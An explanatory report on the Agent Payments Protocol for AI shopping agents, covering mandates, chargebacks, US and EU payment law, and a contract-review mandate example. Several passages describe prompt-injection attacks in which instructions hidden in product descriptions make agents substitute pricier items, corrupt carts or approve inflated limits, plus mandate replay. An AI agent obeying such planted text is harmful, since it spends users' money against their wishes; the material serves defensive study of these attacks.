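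This attack succeeded 73.3% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only 23.3% of the time on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer. It worked to some degree on all 17 Google models in the study. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one of two models from other companies, which suggests that developers can train models to resist it. But the researchers found no pattern by company, price or capability that would help a buyer choose a resistant model.

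These rates reflect a practised attacker, because the researchers refined the wording of their attacks against an undefended agent and reported the final round. They tested only Google's sample for purchases made with the user present. Its sample for unattended purchases sets a price range and a list of permitted payees, but the researchers left testing it live against this attack for future work.

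Version 0.2 can prevent the substitution if the user has already named the exact product, because the merchant's software would reject any other. This doesn't protect a user who has left the choice to the agent, and people often use agents to make that choice for them.

As a defence, the researchers propose that the agent ask the user before it buys the more expensive of two suitable products. But the agent would not ask if she had set a budget, so in the example, the $200 limit would count as permission to buy the $190 pair.

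The records could at least preserve a merchant's false claim about a product. The cart the merchant signs doesn't have to include the product description, so the user may be unable to prove what the shop told her agent. If the merchant also signed the listing, or a hash of it, she would have evidence of the claim her agent relied on. A task receipt should likewise include the performer's signed offer, or a signed hash of it, since a translation company might win the work by falsely claiming to have engineers on its staff.

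### A mandate that misstates the request

The September study's second attack put instructions in product descriptions to make the agent corrupt the cart. The agent might add an item, raise a price or produce a total that didn't match the items. The attack worked in 56% of the scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the merchant's signature on the cart was still valid.

Google's user-present sample sets no constraints, and its software treats an empty list of constraints as satisfied. This may not be a mistake, because the user is supposed to check the exact cart herself in such a purchase. But it makes her check on the trusted surface the main protection against a corrupted cart. The study's 56% figure is the share of bad carts and doesn't measure how many of them a person would have noticed.

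Software can help the user by checking the cart against a record of what the agent displayed, as the researchers' defence does. The products, prices and payee must match, the quantity must not exceed what the user requested, and the items must add up to the total. The researchers report no false alarms from these checks, which don't require a program to judge whether a description is honest. The defence assumes that an honest shopping agent makes the record. That isn't safe under AP2's assumptions, so ordinary code should make the record where the language model can't change it.

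The problem is harder with open mandates, because the user approves limits and never sees the final cart. Aviv and colleagues demonstrate this with a user who wants one camera for at most $50. Her agent is made up of several smaller agents, one of which compares each proposed mandate with her request. The attack goes as follows:

1. The agent's developer releases a new version of the comparing agent's instructions, which allows exceptions when the circumstances seem to justify them.
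2. The merchant claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. The shopping agent writes an open Payment Mandate with a maximum of 8000 cents and no restriction on the payee. The comparing agent accepts the merchant's explanation and gives no warning.
4. The trusted surface describes the extra $30 as headroom for the checkout, and the user approves.
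5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs the closed mandates.

Several things had to go wrong for this to work, and the demonstration shows only that it can happen. Still, it would leave the user in a weak position, because an arbitrator would find an $80 payment under an $80 limit she had approved. The mandates would not include her original request for a $50 camera, though the prompt playback in version 0.1 might have preserved it.

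A mandate can also be wrong without any attacker. For example, an agent may fill in a missing limit when it should have asked the user, or the trusted surface may show a summary that differs from the signed fields. Aviv and colleagues list both among their 48 threats.

AP2's verifiers can't detect such errors because they compare the closed mandate with the open one and have no independent record of what the user wanted. The best place to catch them is the trusted surface, before anybody signs. Aviv and colleagues recommend that it show the exact maximum and state plainly when the mandate allows payment to anyone. They would also allow merchants' text to be used as a source for a price, but never as a reason for a higher limit.

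They also want the trusted surface to reject any maximum above the user's own limit. The surface needs her limit to do this, and if the agent supplies it, a hijacked agent can give $80 as both the limit and the maximum. The check works only if she enters "$50" on the trusted surface herself, or if the surface receives her request in some other way that the agent can't alter.

For a translation, the manufacturer's employee could likewise enter the deadline and the number of pages on a trusted screen.

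### A valid mandate used twice

A mandate can be used twice by accident. Programs routinely repeat a request when the reply is late, and the first request may have gone through. Reuse can also be deliberate. If a mandate appears in a server's logs, someone with access to them could copy it and send it again.

Lan and colleagues built and tested a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times, which they took to be AP2's requirements at the time. They sent it repeated mandates and mandates redirected to the wrong merchant or task, and it accepted them all. This was predictable, because the verifier kept no record of earlier requests and didn't check which merchant or task a mandate was for.

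The researchers then added two checks. The first compares a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action with a hash in the signed mandate. It stopped redirected mandates but not repeats of the same purchase. The second gives each mandate a nonce that the verifier accepts only once, which stopped simple repeats but not redirected mandates. With both checks, the verifier caught every attack in the simulation and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second.

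The experiment used a mock merchant and simulated agents, and it predates version 0.2, which fixes part of the problem. In that version, the merchant must check that the hash in the closed Checkout Mandate matches the latest cart, and the sample closed mandates also name the intended verifier and include a nonce. A copied mandate therefore shouldn't authorize a purchase at another shop.

An agent can sign two different closed mandates under one open mandate. Each would have its own nonce, so a verifier that checked only for repeated nonces would accept both. To prevent this, AP2 forbids the agent from signing a second, overlapping closed mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first.

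Suppose a user wants one pair of gold sneakers and permits two shops. The agent signs a closed mandate for the first shop, which is slow to reply. Hostile text then causes the model to treat the order as failed and request a purchase from the second shop. Before signing a mandate for that purchase, ordinary code checks for a receipt with the first shop's signature, an error status and the hash of the first closed mandate. There is no such receipt, so the code does not sign.

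The check works only if the agent's language model can't alter or invent receipts, so AP2 requires software to protect them from the model. The model must not control the agent key either, or it could skip the check. AP2 suggests that the model request signatures through a tool whose deterministic code checks each closed mandate before signing it. Developers should follow that suggestion, even though the rule itself assigns the duty to avoid double signing to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, the part AP2 trusts least.

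The rule still has some gaps:

- **Optional checks by others.** Credentials providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The main duty falls on the agent, even though AP2 treats it as a potential attacker. A shop can't see an order placed at another shop. A credentials provider can see both payments if they use the same wallet, and it could refuse the second by keeping a list of the open mandates already in use. AP2 should probably require this.
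- **Silence.** The rule has no exception for a shop that never answers. The agent has to wait, or ask the user to approve a new purchase and accept the risk that the first one will still go through.
- **False rejections.** A dishonest shop could sign a rejection and then charge the user anyway, after her agent has bought the shoes elsewhere. The credentials provider may cancel the first payment token, which would prevent the charge, but this is optional too. If the charge did go through, the signed rejection would be strong evidence against the shop.

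A mandate for a task that isn't a purchase may have no equivalent of the credentials provider. If the manufacturer's agent ordered the same translation from two companies, neither would know about the other's order unless both reported to a shared register or the manufacturer kept one.

Aviv and colleagues still list double use as a threat to version 0.2. They rate it medium, at 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 when several agents use one mandate at the same time. The same problem arises when an agent passes work to others. Their five demonstrations cover only threats rated high, and nobody appears to have repeated the eBay simulation with version 0.2, so AP2's rule on rejection receipts has no published test.

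## A disputed purchase: what card rules and law add to the evidence

A chargeback is a card payment that the cardholder's bank takes back from the merchant's side after a complaint. Card network rules govern the procedure, including how much weight a signed mandate gets as evidence. AP2 leaves it to the networks to decide who is liable. The dispute table in the version 0.1 specification, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, is "not a binding contract of any kind", and version 0.2 excludes dispute resolution from its scope.

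### The gold sneakers as a chargeback

In the first section, a user told her bank that she had wanted plain white sneakers, not the $199 gold pair her agent bought. Visa's *Merchant Dispute Resolution Best Practices* (2019) sets out the steps that follow:

1. Her bank sends the dispute to the company that processes the merchant's card payments.
2. The processor forwards it to the merchant.
3. The merchant accepts the dispute and pays, or rejects it and sends supporting documents.

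If the documents don't persuade her bank, the dispute can go to another round, called pre-arbitration, after which either side can ask the network to rule. For Mastercard payments, Elavon's *Chargeback Hub MasterCard Reason Codes* allows 45 days for the processor's rebuttal, 45 for the bank to open pre-arbitration, 30 for the processor's response and 10 for the bank to escalate. The dispute could therefore take 130 days to reach the network. Visa charges $600 for a ruling, according to Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants. That is three times the price of the sneakers, so one side will probably give up before asking for a ruling.

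Her bank must also categorize the complaint. Visa (2024) has separate conditions for goods that never arrive and goods that are not as described, and Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023) has similar ones. Neither network has a public category for agent purchases, according to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a vendor's newsletter. The gold sneakers match the merchant's description, so the user would have to claim she never authorized the payment.

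According to TinyFish's *The Dispute File Is the Spec*, Visa expects a merchant contesting such a claim to show that someone verified the cardholder's identity, that the goods reached a verified address, and that the device and card match an earlier undisputed purchase. If the agent runs on a rented server, that server may not match any device she has used before. The Checkout Mandate can help because it lists the gold pair, but the networks' dispute files have no field for a mandate's contents, so the merchant would have to attach it as an ordinary document.

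The user pays unless the merchant loses the dispute, in which case the merchant returns the $199 and may not get the shoes back. The agent's provider has no part in this procedure, even though it may have caused the mistake. Under AP2's first version, responsibility was meant to fall on the user, merchant or issuer in most cases, and on the AI agent only if a crucial decision by the agent was wrong. Since an agent has no money, that exception must refer to the company behind it. The user or the merchant would need to bring a separate claim against that company.

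### Six scenarios and what the mandates settle

| Scenario in AP2's table | Evidence AP2 lists | What the mandates settle |
|---|---|---|
| The user made the purchase and falsely denies it | The Cart or Intent Mandate she signed | Most of the dispute, if her own key signed |
| The agent picked the wrong item and the user approved it | The signed cart with that item | That she approved it, but not why |
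| The agent bought something outside the user's limits | The Intent Mandate, compared with the cart | That the agent broke a limit, if the limit is precise, but not who pays |
| The merchant never delivers | The mandate and proof of payment, with no proof of shipment | What the merchant owed |
| A thief takes over the user's account | Sign-in and signing records | Very little |
| An attacker alters the order in transit | Signature checks | Nearly all of it |

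The altered order is the easiest case. If an attacker changes the delivery address, the signature no longer matches, and a merchant that ships anyway has ignored a failed check. Account takeover is much harder, because a thief who can unlock the user's phone can also produce a valid signature. The user's bank has to look at other evidence, such as which device signed and whether someone had recently registered a new key.

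When an agent exceeds a limit, the records may show more than one failure. Suppose the limit was $200 and the agent spent $250. The agent should not have signed, and the credentials provider should have rejected the payment. An arbitrator could prove both failures from the mandates, but AP2 has no rule for dividing the $50 between the agent and the provider, or for deciding whether the user gets back the whole $250.

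### The wrong shoes, with the user's approval

In AP2's example of an approved mistake, an agent puts blue shoes in the cart instead of red ones, and the user signs without noticing. A complaint that goods are "not as described" depends on how the merchant described them, so her conversation with the agent is irrelevant. If the shop advertised blue shoes and sent blue shoes, she would probably lose the dispute.

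She would have a better case if she could prove that the shop misled her agent, for example by falsely claiming that a cheaper pair was discontinued. Visa's 2024 guide has a separate condition for misrepresentation, although a false claim about a different pair may not qualify.

Visa's *Not as Described or Defective Merchandise/Services, Condition 13.3* adds that a merchant's return policy doesn't affect these disputes. A shop that sends damaged shoes can't defend itself with a no-refunds clause, even one the user signed as part of the cart. Visa also treats the merchant of record, normally the business that charged the card, as the liable party. If the agent's provider charged the user and then paid the shop itself, the provider would have to answer the chargeback, which seems fairer when its agent chose the wrong colour.

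When a mistaken purchase involves no fraud, returning the shoes may be easier than disputing the payment. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so the user can get her money back even though the mandate proves she approved the blue pair. The buyer of the balcony seats in the earlier concert example could not use this right because it doesn't cover tickets for an event on a fixed date.

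### The merchant who never delivers

The mandates and receipts can prove the order and the payment, but they can't show that no parcel came.

Card rules deal with this by making the merchant produce the evidence. Under Visa's *Merchandise/Services Not Received, Condition 13.1*, a merchant that didn't deliver as agreed should accept the dispute. A merchant that contests the dispute has to document its defence, for example by showing that the customer cancelled before the expected delivery date. This is sensible because a merchant can keep a carrier's delivery record, while a customer can't document a parcel that never arrived. Two companies could copy this rule in their contract by requiring the performer to prove that it delivered a task's output.

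Even a carrier's record doesn't show what was in the box. If the box was empty, the bank would have to weigh the user's photographs and description of what arrived against the shop's packing records.

Some of these disputes arise long after the payment. Visa allows up to 540 days to file a dispute in certain cases of delayed delivery, such as pre-orders and travel, according to Chargeflow. But its rules for agent purchases require the order confirmation to be available for only 120 days after processing. If a user's agent buys July concert tickets on 10 January, that period ends on 10 May, before she can discover that the tickets don't work. Merchants and agent providers should keep the confirmation and the mandates until the deadline for a dispute has passed.

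### Network rules by late 2026

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (Chargeflow, 2026) describes the edition of 24 October, in which section 4.1.23 covers agent platforms. Before an agent can store a card or act on payment instructions, the cardholder must consent and have her identity verified. The instructions need an expiry date, and the agent may use only criteria the cardholder has set.

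The most important rule in a dispute makes the cardholder responsible for "any actions" taken by an Agentic Payment Provider, Visa's term for the business behind the agent. TinyFish quotes Visa as treating those actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". This helps a merchant whose customer blames her agent for the gold sneakers. The rule is harder to reconcile with the duty to follow the cardholder's criteria because, read literally, it would make her responsible for a $300 purchase even if she had set a $200 limit.

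Her bank probably can't apply the rule that literally. Visa's rules bind the businesses in its network but can't remove her protection under federal law. According to Chargeflow, the existing dispute rules still apply, and Visa has added no separate procedure for agent purchases.

*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a 2026 analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, compared the two networks and found that Mastercard's public rules did not mention agents. Mastercard had instead put its requirements in programs such as Agent Pay. Chargeflow found no new dispute rules in Mastercard's 30 September expansion of Agent Pay or in the draft framework EMVCo published that month. When Fourez announced Verifiable Intent, he didn't explain who would bear a loss.

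American Express has taken a different approach from Visa. It has committed to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. If that commitment covers the wrong sneakers, a user might get her money back with an American Express card but not with a Visa card, even if the mandates were identical.

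Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes liability between the merchant, issuer and agent platform as largely unresolved, except in cases of straightforward fraud. *10 payment priorities agentic commerce*, from Visa's consulting arm, also calls for new liability frameworks for purchases made in the user's absence.

Nobody appears to have reported a dispute decided on the basis of a signed mandate. There may have been one, because banks and merchants settle most disputes privately and card networks don't routinely publish their rulings.

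### Whether the wrong item is "unauthorized" in US law

Two US regulations limit what a consumer can lose to unauthorized payments. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from bank accounts, while Regulation Z covers credit cards.

| | Regulation E | Regulation Z |
|---|---|---|
| Authority that the other person must lack | Actual | Actual, implied or apparent |
| Benefit to the consumer | None | None |
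| The most she can lose | $50 if she reports within two business days, then $500, with no limit on later transfers if she misses the 60-day deadline | $50 |

Suppose the user set a $150 limit for a debit card purchase and her agent spent $199. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives her card to someone, such as a relative or co-worker, is fully liable for that person's transactions, even those that exceed her instructions, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card. If the same rule applies to the agent's provider, the $199 payment counts as authorized.

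Her bank could argue instead that the agent is only a program she uses. In that case she initiated the payment herself, and Regulation E defines an unauthorized transfer as one initiated by someone else. She seems to lose on either view. She also has the sneakers, which the bank might count as a benefit.

FBT Gibbons tentatively reaches a similar conclusion about an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. No court or regulator appears to have settled the question. As of November 2026, Chargeflow had found no guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes both regulations.

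Account takeover is different, since the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if the person behind it got the card or code through fraud or robbery. A hijacked agent falls somewhere in between, because an attacker who hides instructions in a product page hasn't taken the user's card but has caused a payment she didn't want. Her claim would be strongest if the money went to the attacker and she received nothing.

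Under Regulation Z, a merchant can also rely on apparent authority, which arises when a person's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone may act for her. Signing a mandate could be such conduct. In version 0.1 of AP2, the merchant could read the user's budget and would have had trouble claiming that the agent seemed free to exceed it. Version 0.2 normally hides the price limit from the merchant. If the agent overspends and the credentials provider fails to notice, the merchant has a better argument that the agent appeared to have authority. This privacy protection may make it harder for the user to dispute the purchase as unauthorized.

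Regulation Z also lets her dispute billing errors, which include charges for goods that she or her "designee" did not accept, or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. She must notify her bank within 60 days of the first statement with the error. This would help if the shop agreed to send gold sneakers but sent white ones. It probably wouldn't help if her agent ordered the gold pair by mistake, since the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

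Regulation E offers no equivalent protection when goods don't arrive. A debit card user whose parcel is missing has to rely mainly on the card network's chargeback rules or pursue the merchant herself.

### Amount and payee in EU law

The EU's second Payment Services Directive generally requires banks to check the payer's identity with at least two independent factors for online payments. For a remote payment, the check must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, a requirement called dynamic linking. Under Article 5 of the accompanying technical standards, the payer must know both, and the authentication code becomes invalid if either changes.

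A purchase with the user present fits this well. She sees €199 and the shop's name, and approves that payment. If the shop then asks for €209, her approval doesn't cover it.

An open mandate is harder to fit into these rules. If it allows up to €200 at any of five shops, the user approves it without a specific amount or a single payee. The closed mandate has both, but her agent signs it, and the agent can't supply her fingerprint or receive a passcode on her phone. FBT Gibbons considers whether the payment could count as initiated by the merchant under an earlier authorization. But card rules link such payments to an earlier transaction that the customer authenticated, and she may never have dealt with the shop her agent picks.

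Visa uses a passkey to tie each agent payment to a verified user and her explicit instruction, and says this supports compliance with the EU's authentication rules. TinyFish reports that more than 30 European issuers and four merchants took part in the live purchases that Visa announced in July 2026. The issuers' participation is evidence that banks will accept the arrangement, but it doesn't establish in law that every open mandate satisfies Article 5.

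Dynamic linking also doesn't cover the goods. If the user approved €199 to the right shop, the payment may be authorized even though the sneakers are the wrong colour. Under the directive, if a user denies authorizing a payment, the bank's record that someone used her card or other payment instrument isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorized it. A bank would therefore be unwise to rely on a valid signature alone.

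The European Commission proposed more specific rules on 11 November 2026 as part of its Digital Fairness Act. According to Chargeflow, consumers could choose whether an agent must ask them to confirm every purchase, some, or none. If a merchant pays the agent's provider for proposing a contract, the provider would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. The chosen setting and each confirmation would be useful evidence. But the proposal isn't law, and it leaves the validity of the contract to national law.

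### The same dispute without a card network

A buyer can lose most of this protection by paying another way. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins. FBT Gibbons points out that these payments settle immediately and that the consumer has no right to a chargeback. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse a payment, but they usually do so only when a court or law enforcement asks.

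In the translation example, the companies are arguing about a missing warning. No payment rule determines who was responsible for it, so they have to start with contract law.

The main text in the United States is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted. It applies when both parties have agreed to deal electronically. Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. If the act covered the translation order, neither company could avoid the contract just because software had negotiated it.

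Under the official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded the customer about C$812. The manufacturer would therefore have difficulty disowning "looks fine" just because a program wrote it. It would have a better argument if the translation company had seen a credential that allowed the agent to order translations but not approve them.

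Two other sections of the act bear directly on signed records:

- **Who sent the record.** Section 9 allows a company to prove in any manner that a record came from the other side, including by showing that a security procedure works. A digital signature is useful evidence for this, but the act doesn't make it conclusive.
- **Errors in transmission.** Section 10 applies when the parties agree on a procedure for detecting changes or errors. If one follows it and the other doesn't, the first can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have revealed. Suppose the companies had agreed to compare digests of every file. The manufacturer signed the digest of 40 pages, and the translation company never checked the 39 pages it received. The manufacturer would have a good argument that the 39-page version doesn't bind it.

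For companies in the EU, the eIDAS Regulation gives some signed records more weight. If a company uses a qualified electronic seal, obtained through an approved provider, courts presume that the sealed data is intact and came from that company. Courts also presume that the time on a qualified timestamp is accurate, which would help with the disagreements over clocks described earlier. A signature made with an ordinary agent key gets neither presumption, though a court can't reject it just because it is electronic.

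None of these laws determines whether 39 translated pages were enough. The companies have to define that in their terms of service, along with how long each side keeps the files, when silence counts as approval, and who pays if a warning goes missing. The terms may also leave the manufacturer with very little compensation, because service providers often limit their liability to the fee. Here that would be €1,600, possibly much less than the cost of reprinting the manual. A later section covers how to judge the quality of the work.

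The terms can also name an arbitrator, who can examine the signatures and appoint a translator to compare the texts. Courts in more than 170 countries can enforce the award under the New York Convention. But the companies have to agree to arbitration, ideally before a dispute arises, and the fees could exceed the value of the job. If the companies are in different EU countries, the European Small Claims Procedure is a cheaper option for claims of up to €5,000.

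Arbitration can replace the network's ruling in a single case, but it doesn't give a company one adjudicator for everyone it deals with. A merchant that accepts Visa cards has agreed to the same dispute procedure for customers of thousands of banks. The manufacturer's agent might use ten translation companies and face ten sets of terms, some of which send disputes to foreign courts. Visa can disqualify an agent provider from its network, whereas the manufacturer can only stop using a bad translator and perhaps warn others.

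The companies can imitate a chargeback by having a third party hold the €1,600 fee until the manufacturer approves the work. But they can't reverse the work itself. A refund wouldn't undo the disclosure of a confidential manual to the translation company, or add the missing warning to the copies that customers already have.

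## A contract-review task written as a mandate

AP2's payment mandates are one use of a broader authorization model. *Agent Authorization*, the AP2 page that defines the model, says the model "could be applied more generally in the future", although all the worked examples are purchases. The user approves a mandate, and a verifier checks it and returns a signed receipt. None of these steps requires a payment, so the verifier could be a firm that reviews contracts or a server that stores files.

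A general standard may eventually come from the FIDO Alliance. Besides the payments group that received AP2, it has an Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, which works on how users delegate actions to agents. That group's first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

### What a new mandate type needs

The `vct` field holds the new type's name, which must be unique. AP2 recommends starting the name with a prefix based on a web domain the author controls, written backwards, so that two organizations don't pick the same name by accident. AP2's own names end in a version number. An author who does the same can later add a required field and publish version 2 without breaking software built for version 1.

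The author also has to write a schema that lists each field, its format and whether the holder may hide it. An open mandate can omit required fields that the parties haven't settled yet, but the closed mandate must include them all.

Each constraint also needs an evaluation rule, the procedure for testing it. The rule has to cover details that people usually take for granted. Suppose the limit is €2,000 and a vendor quotes €1,800 plus 20% tax, for a total of €2,160. One program might accept the quote and another reject it unless the rule specifies whether the limit includes tax.

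AP2 requires a verifier to check that the values in the open mandate are unchanged in the closed one. Read literally, this rule would block AP2's own sneaker purchase, where the type changes from `mandate.checkout.open.1` to `mandate.checkout.1`. The rule is presumably meant for the terms of the deal, so whoever defines a new type should list the fields that have to match.

Companies also have to agree on a type before they can use it. If ten vendors each published their own type, a customer's agent would have to support all ten. Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, proposes a common core for all industries, with separately governed vocabularies for the terms each industry needs.

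### Four hundred contracts by Friday

The following example is invented. A company has 400 supplier contracts and wants to know which of them renew automatically, so that it can cancel some in time. Its contracts manager tells the company's agent to have a vendor's agent find the automatic-renewal clauses by Friday, within the EU, for at most €2,000. The agent drafts an open mandate, and the manager approves it on a trusted surface on Monday morning. With its long values shortened, it looks like this:

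```json
{
  "vct": "com.example.contract_review.open.1",
  "instruction": "Find every clause that renews a contract unless a party gives notice.",
  "input_digest": "Qm4xT9aL",
  "approver_key": "the contracts manager's public key",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "com.example.performers", "allowed": ["vendor.example"]},
    {"type": "com.example.price", "currency": "EUR", "max_cents": 200000},
    {"type": "com.example.deadline", "latest": "2026-12-04T17:00:00Z"},
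    {"type": "com.example.output", "format": "csv", "rows": 400},
    {"type": "com.example.region", "allowed": ["EU"]}
  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": "the company agent's public key"},
  "iat": 1796029200,
  "exp": 1796115600
}
```

The `input_digest` field identifies the contracts. The agent hashes each file, lists the 400 digests in a manifest, and hashes the manifest. If a contract goes missing, the parties can compare digests to identify it. A single hash of the whole archive would show only that something had changed.

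The agent has made several choices that the manager should check. It has turned "by Friday" into 17:00 UTC on 4 December 2026. It has also defined automatic renewal, a term that reviewers can interpret differently. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) tested language models on a public set of contracts whose "Renewal Term" category covers both automatic extensions and extensions that one party can choose by giving notice. A vendor that used that category would report clauses this company didn't ask for. AP2's own mandates no longer have a field for plain-language instructions, but a task like this one needs one.

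The `exp` field sets the deadline for placing the order, not for finishing the work. The agent has 24 hours, until Tuesday morning. If the agent's developer set the field to Friday evening instead, the agent could order the review on Friday afternoon.

The vendor can see from the `approver_key` field whose approval will count. The company's agent may order the review, but only the contracts manager can approve the result. In the translation dispute, a field like this would have shown the translation company that it shouldn't rely on "looks fine" from a purchasing agent.

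The vendor can read the €2,000 limit in this mandate. To hide it, the company could move the limit to a linked Payment Mandate.

### From a cart to a statement of work

The vendor's agent responds to the request with a statement of work, a document that sets out what the vendor will do, when and for how much. The vendor's own software signs it, just as a merchant's software signs a cart. The company's agent then puts the signed statement in a closed mandate. It is shown here in readable form:

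```json
{
  "vct": "com.example.contract_review.1",
  "instruction": "Find every clause that renews a contract unless a party gives notice.",
  "input_digest": "Qm4xT9aL",
  "approver_key": "the contracts manager's public key",
  "work_jwt": {
    "performer": "vendor.example",
    "price": {"currency": "EUR", "cents": 180000, "tax_included": true},
    "deliver_by": "2026-12-04T12:00:00Z",
    "output": {"format": "csv", "rows": 400},
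    "region": "EU"
  },
  "work_hash": "7dKwPz2e",
  "aud": "vendor.example",
  "nonce": "b3Fs90Xk",
  "sd_hash": "Hc81vRnu"
}
```

The agent signs this record with its agent key. As in AP2, `sd_hash` links the record to the open mandate. `work_hash` serves the same purpose as AP2's `checkout_hash`.

The vendor now runs a merchant's checks on the statement of work, and confirms that the instruction, input and approver haven't changed. If everything passes, it signs a mandate receipt:

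```json
{
  "iss": "https://vendor.example",
  "result": "success",
  "reference": "t5YbE0sk",
  "order_id": "CR-1182"
}
```

As in AP2's payment receipts, `reference` ties the vendor's acceptance to one closed mandate. AP2's general receipt format requires `iss`, `result` and `reference`, and allows extra fields such as the order number. AP2's own Checkout Receipt uses `status` instead of `result`, so software written for one format may not read the other. The author of a new receipt type should choose one name and use it consistently.

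| In a purchase | In the contract review |
|---|---|
| The user | The contracts manager |
| The shopping agent | The company's agent |
| The merchant | The vendor |
| The cart, signed by the merchant | The statement of work, signed by the vendor |
| The merchant's check of the Checkout Mandate | The vendor's check of the closed mandate |
| The Checkout Receipt | The mandate receipt |

In an AP2 purchase, the credentials provider checks the price limit independently of the merchant. In the contract-review task, the vendor is the only outside verifier, and it profits from accepting the order. The company can compensate by running the same checks in its own deterministic code before letting the agent sign.

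AP2 defines four errors for a rejected mandate, and each would have a use here:

| Error | Possible cause in the contract review | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| `invalid_credential` | A signature doesn't match | Stop, because this mandate can't succeed |
| `invalid_mandate` | The mandate covers contract review, but the agent has ordered a translation | Stop and get the right mandate |
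| `unresolved_constraint` | The vendor's software has no rule for `com.example.region` | Ask the manager to approve the exact statement of work |
| `mandates_not_supported` | The vendor takes orders only by email | Order in the usual way |

Asking the manager to approve the exact statement might well be the best choice for a single order. She would read one page and sign the closed mandate herself, and nobody would have to write evaluation rules. Open mandates are more useful when an agent places many orders unattended. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposed framework for handing tasks to agents, also accepts that checks of this kind can add more overhead than a short, low-risk task justifies.

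The company could also use AP2's existing Checkout Mandate, because AP2 doesn't restrict what a merchant puts in its signed cart. The vendor could list the review as a product and put the statement of work in the cart, and the company's manager could approve that cart directly. In an unattended order, though, existing software would have to reject a mandate that constrains the deadline or the region, because it has no rule for either.

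### When each requirement can be tested

An AP2 verifier tests the constraints before the agent acts. This works for a purchase because the cart already contains the items and the total. But on Monday the vendor can't test whether it will deliver 400 rows on Friday, so its software could not resolve a constraint on the finished file and would have to reject the order.

The constraints on the deadline, output and region therefore test only the vendor's promises. The deadline constraint passes because the statement of work promises delivery at noon on Friday, and it would pass even if the vendor could not finish by then. Somebody has to test the delivered work later, and AP2 has no step for that.

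| When | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | Performer | The vendor is on the company's list |
| Before work starts | Input | The files match the 400 digests in the manifest |
| Before work starts | Price | €1,800 is within the €2,000 limit |
| On delivery | Rows | The file has one row for each of the 400 contracts |
| On delivery | Format | Each row has the contract's name, a "yes" or "no", and the clause if there is one |
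| On delivery | Time | The file arrived by 17:00 UTC on Friday |
| On delivery | Quotations | Each quoted clause appears word for word in its contract |
| Only by judgment | Findings | Each quoted clause does renew the contract automatically |
| Only by judgment | Omissions | The contracts marked "no" have no such clause |

The company can send the manifest with the order and wait until the vendor accepts before sending the contracts. This avoids giving confidential contracts to a vendor that may turn down the job. Once the contracts arrive, the vendor compares their digests with those in the manifest before its agent starts work.

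Madhira draws a similar distinction between checks during the work and evidence for later, and argues that a common standard has to support both. In one scenario, an insurer's agent negotiates a claim within set limits, which the other side has to check within minutes or hours. In another, an agent collects test certificates for an aircraft part, and an investigator may need them years later. These scenarios come from professional experience rather than a tested system. The contract review also needs both, since the vendor checks the price on Monday and a lawyer may examine the findings the following year.

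*Intelligent AI Delegation* would go further and have the requester hand over a task only if the result can be verified precisely. If a result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the requester should split the task into smaller parts until it can verify each one. *DelegateEval* (2026) also concludes that the parties should decide in advance how they will demonstrate completion. This is easiest when software can inspect the outcome. For example, *DelegateEval* describes AppWorld, a test for agents in which software examines the state of an application to see whether the agent finished the task and whether it changed anything it shouldn't have.

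The company has already split its review into 400 small questions. This makes a "yes" easy to verify, because the vendor has to quote a clause that a person can read in a few seconds, but it barely helps verify a "no". To confirm that a 30-page contract has no renewal clause, somebody has to read all 30 pages, which is the work the company paid the vendor to do. Splitting the question further, such as by page, would not reduce the reading.

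### Where the vendor processes the contracts

The region constraint passes if the vendor writes "EU" in its statement of work. The vendor's signature proves that it made this promise, but not that it kept it. The finished file would be identical if the vendor had processed the contracts in Virginia.

The company therefore needs evidence from someone other than the vendor. The vendor's cloud provider could sign a statement that the job ran in its Frankfurt data centre, or an auditor could inspect the vendor's systems. For sensitive data, *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly recommends that a trusted service attest to a performer's progress without showing the requester the raw logs. It also recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which let a performer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. Such a proof would not show where the job ran, because the location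 does not affect whether the computation is correct.

Outside evidence covers only the systems somebody examined. The cloud provider can't rule out that an employee downloaded the contracts to a laptop in London, or that the vendor's agent sent them to a subcontractor. The evaluation rule also has to define "EU", since a vendor might assume that a data centre in Norway qualifies. If location matters a lot, the company may do better to keep the contracts on its own EU server and have the vendor's software run there.

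### Thirty-seven clauses found, 52 in the contracts

Suppose the vendor delivers its file at 11:42 UTC on Friday. The file has 400 rows in the right format, and 37 of them list a renewal clause. All 37 quotations match the contracts, and all 37 clauses do provide for automatic renewal. Every signature is valid and every mechanical check passes.

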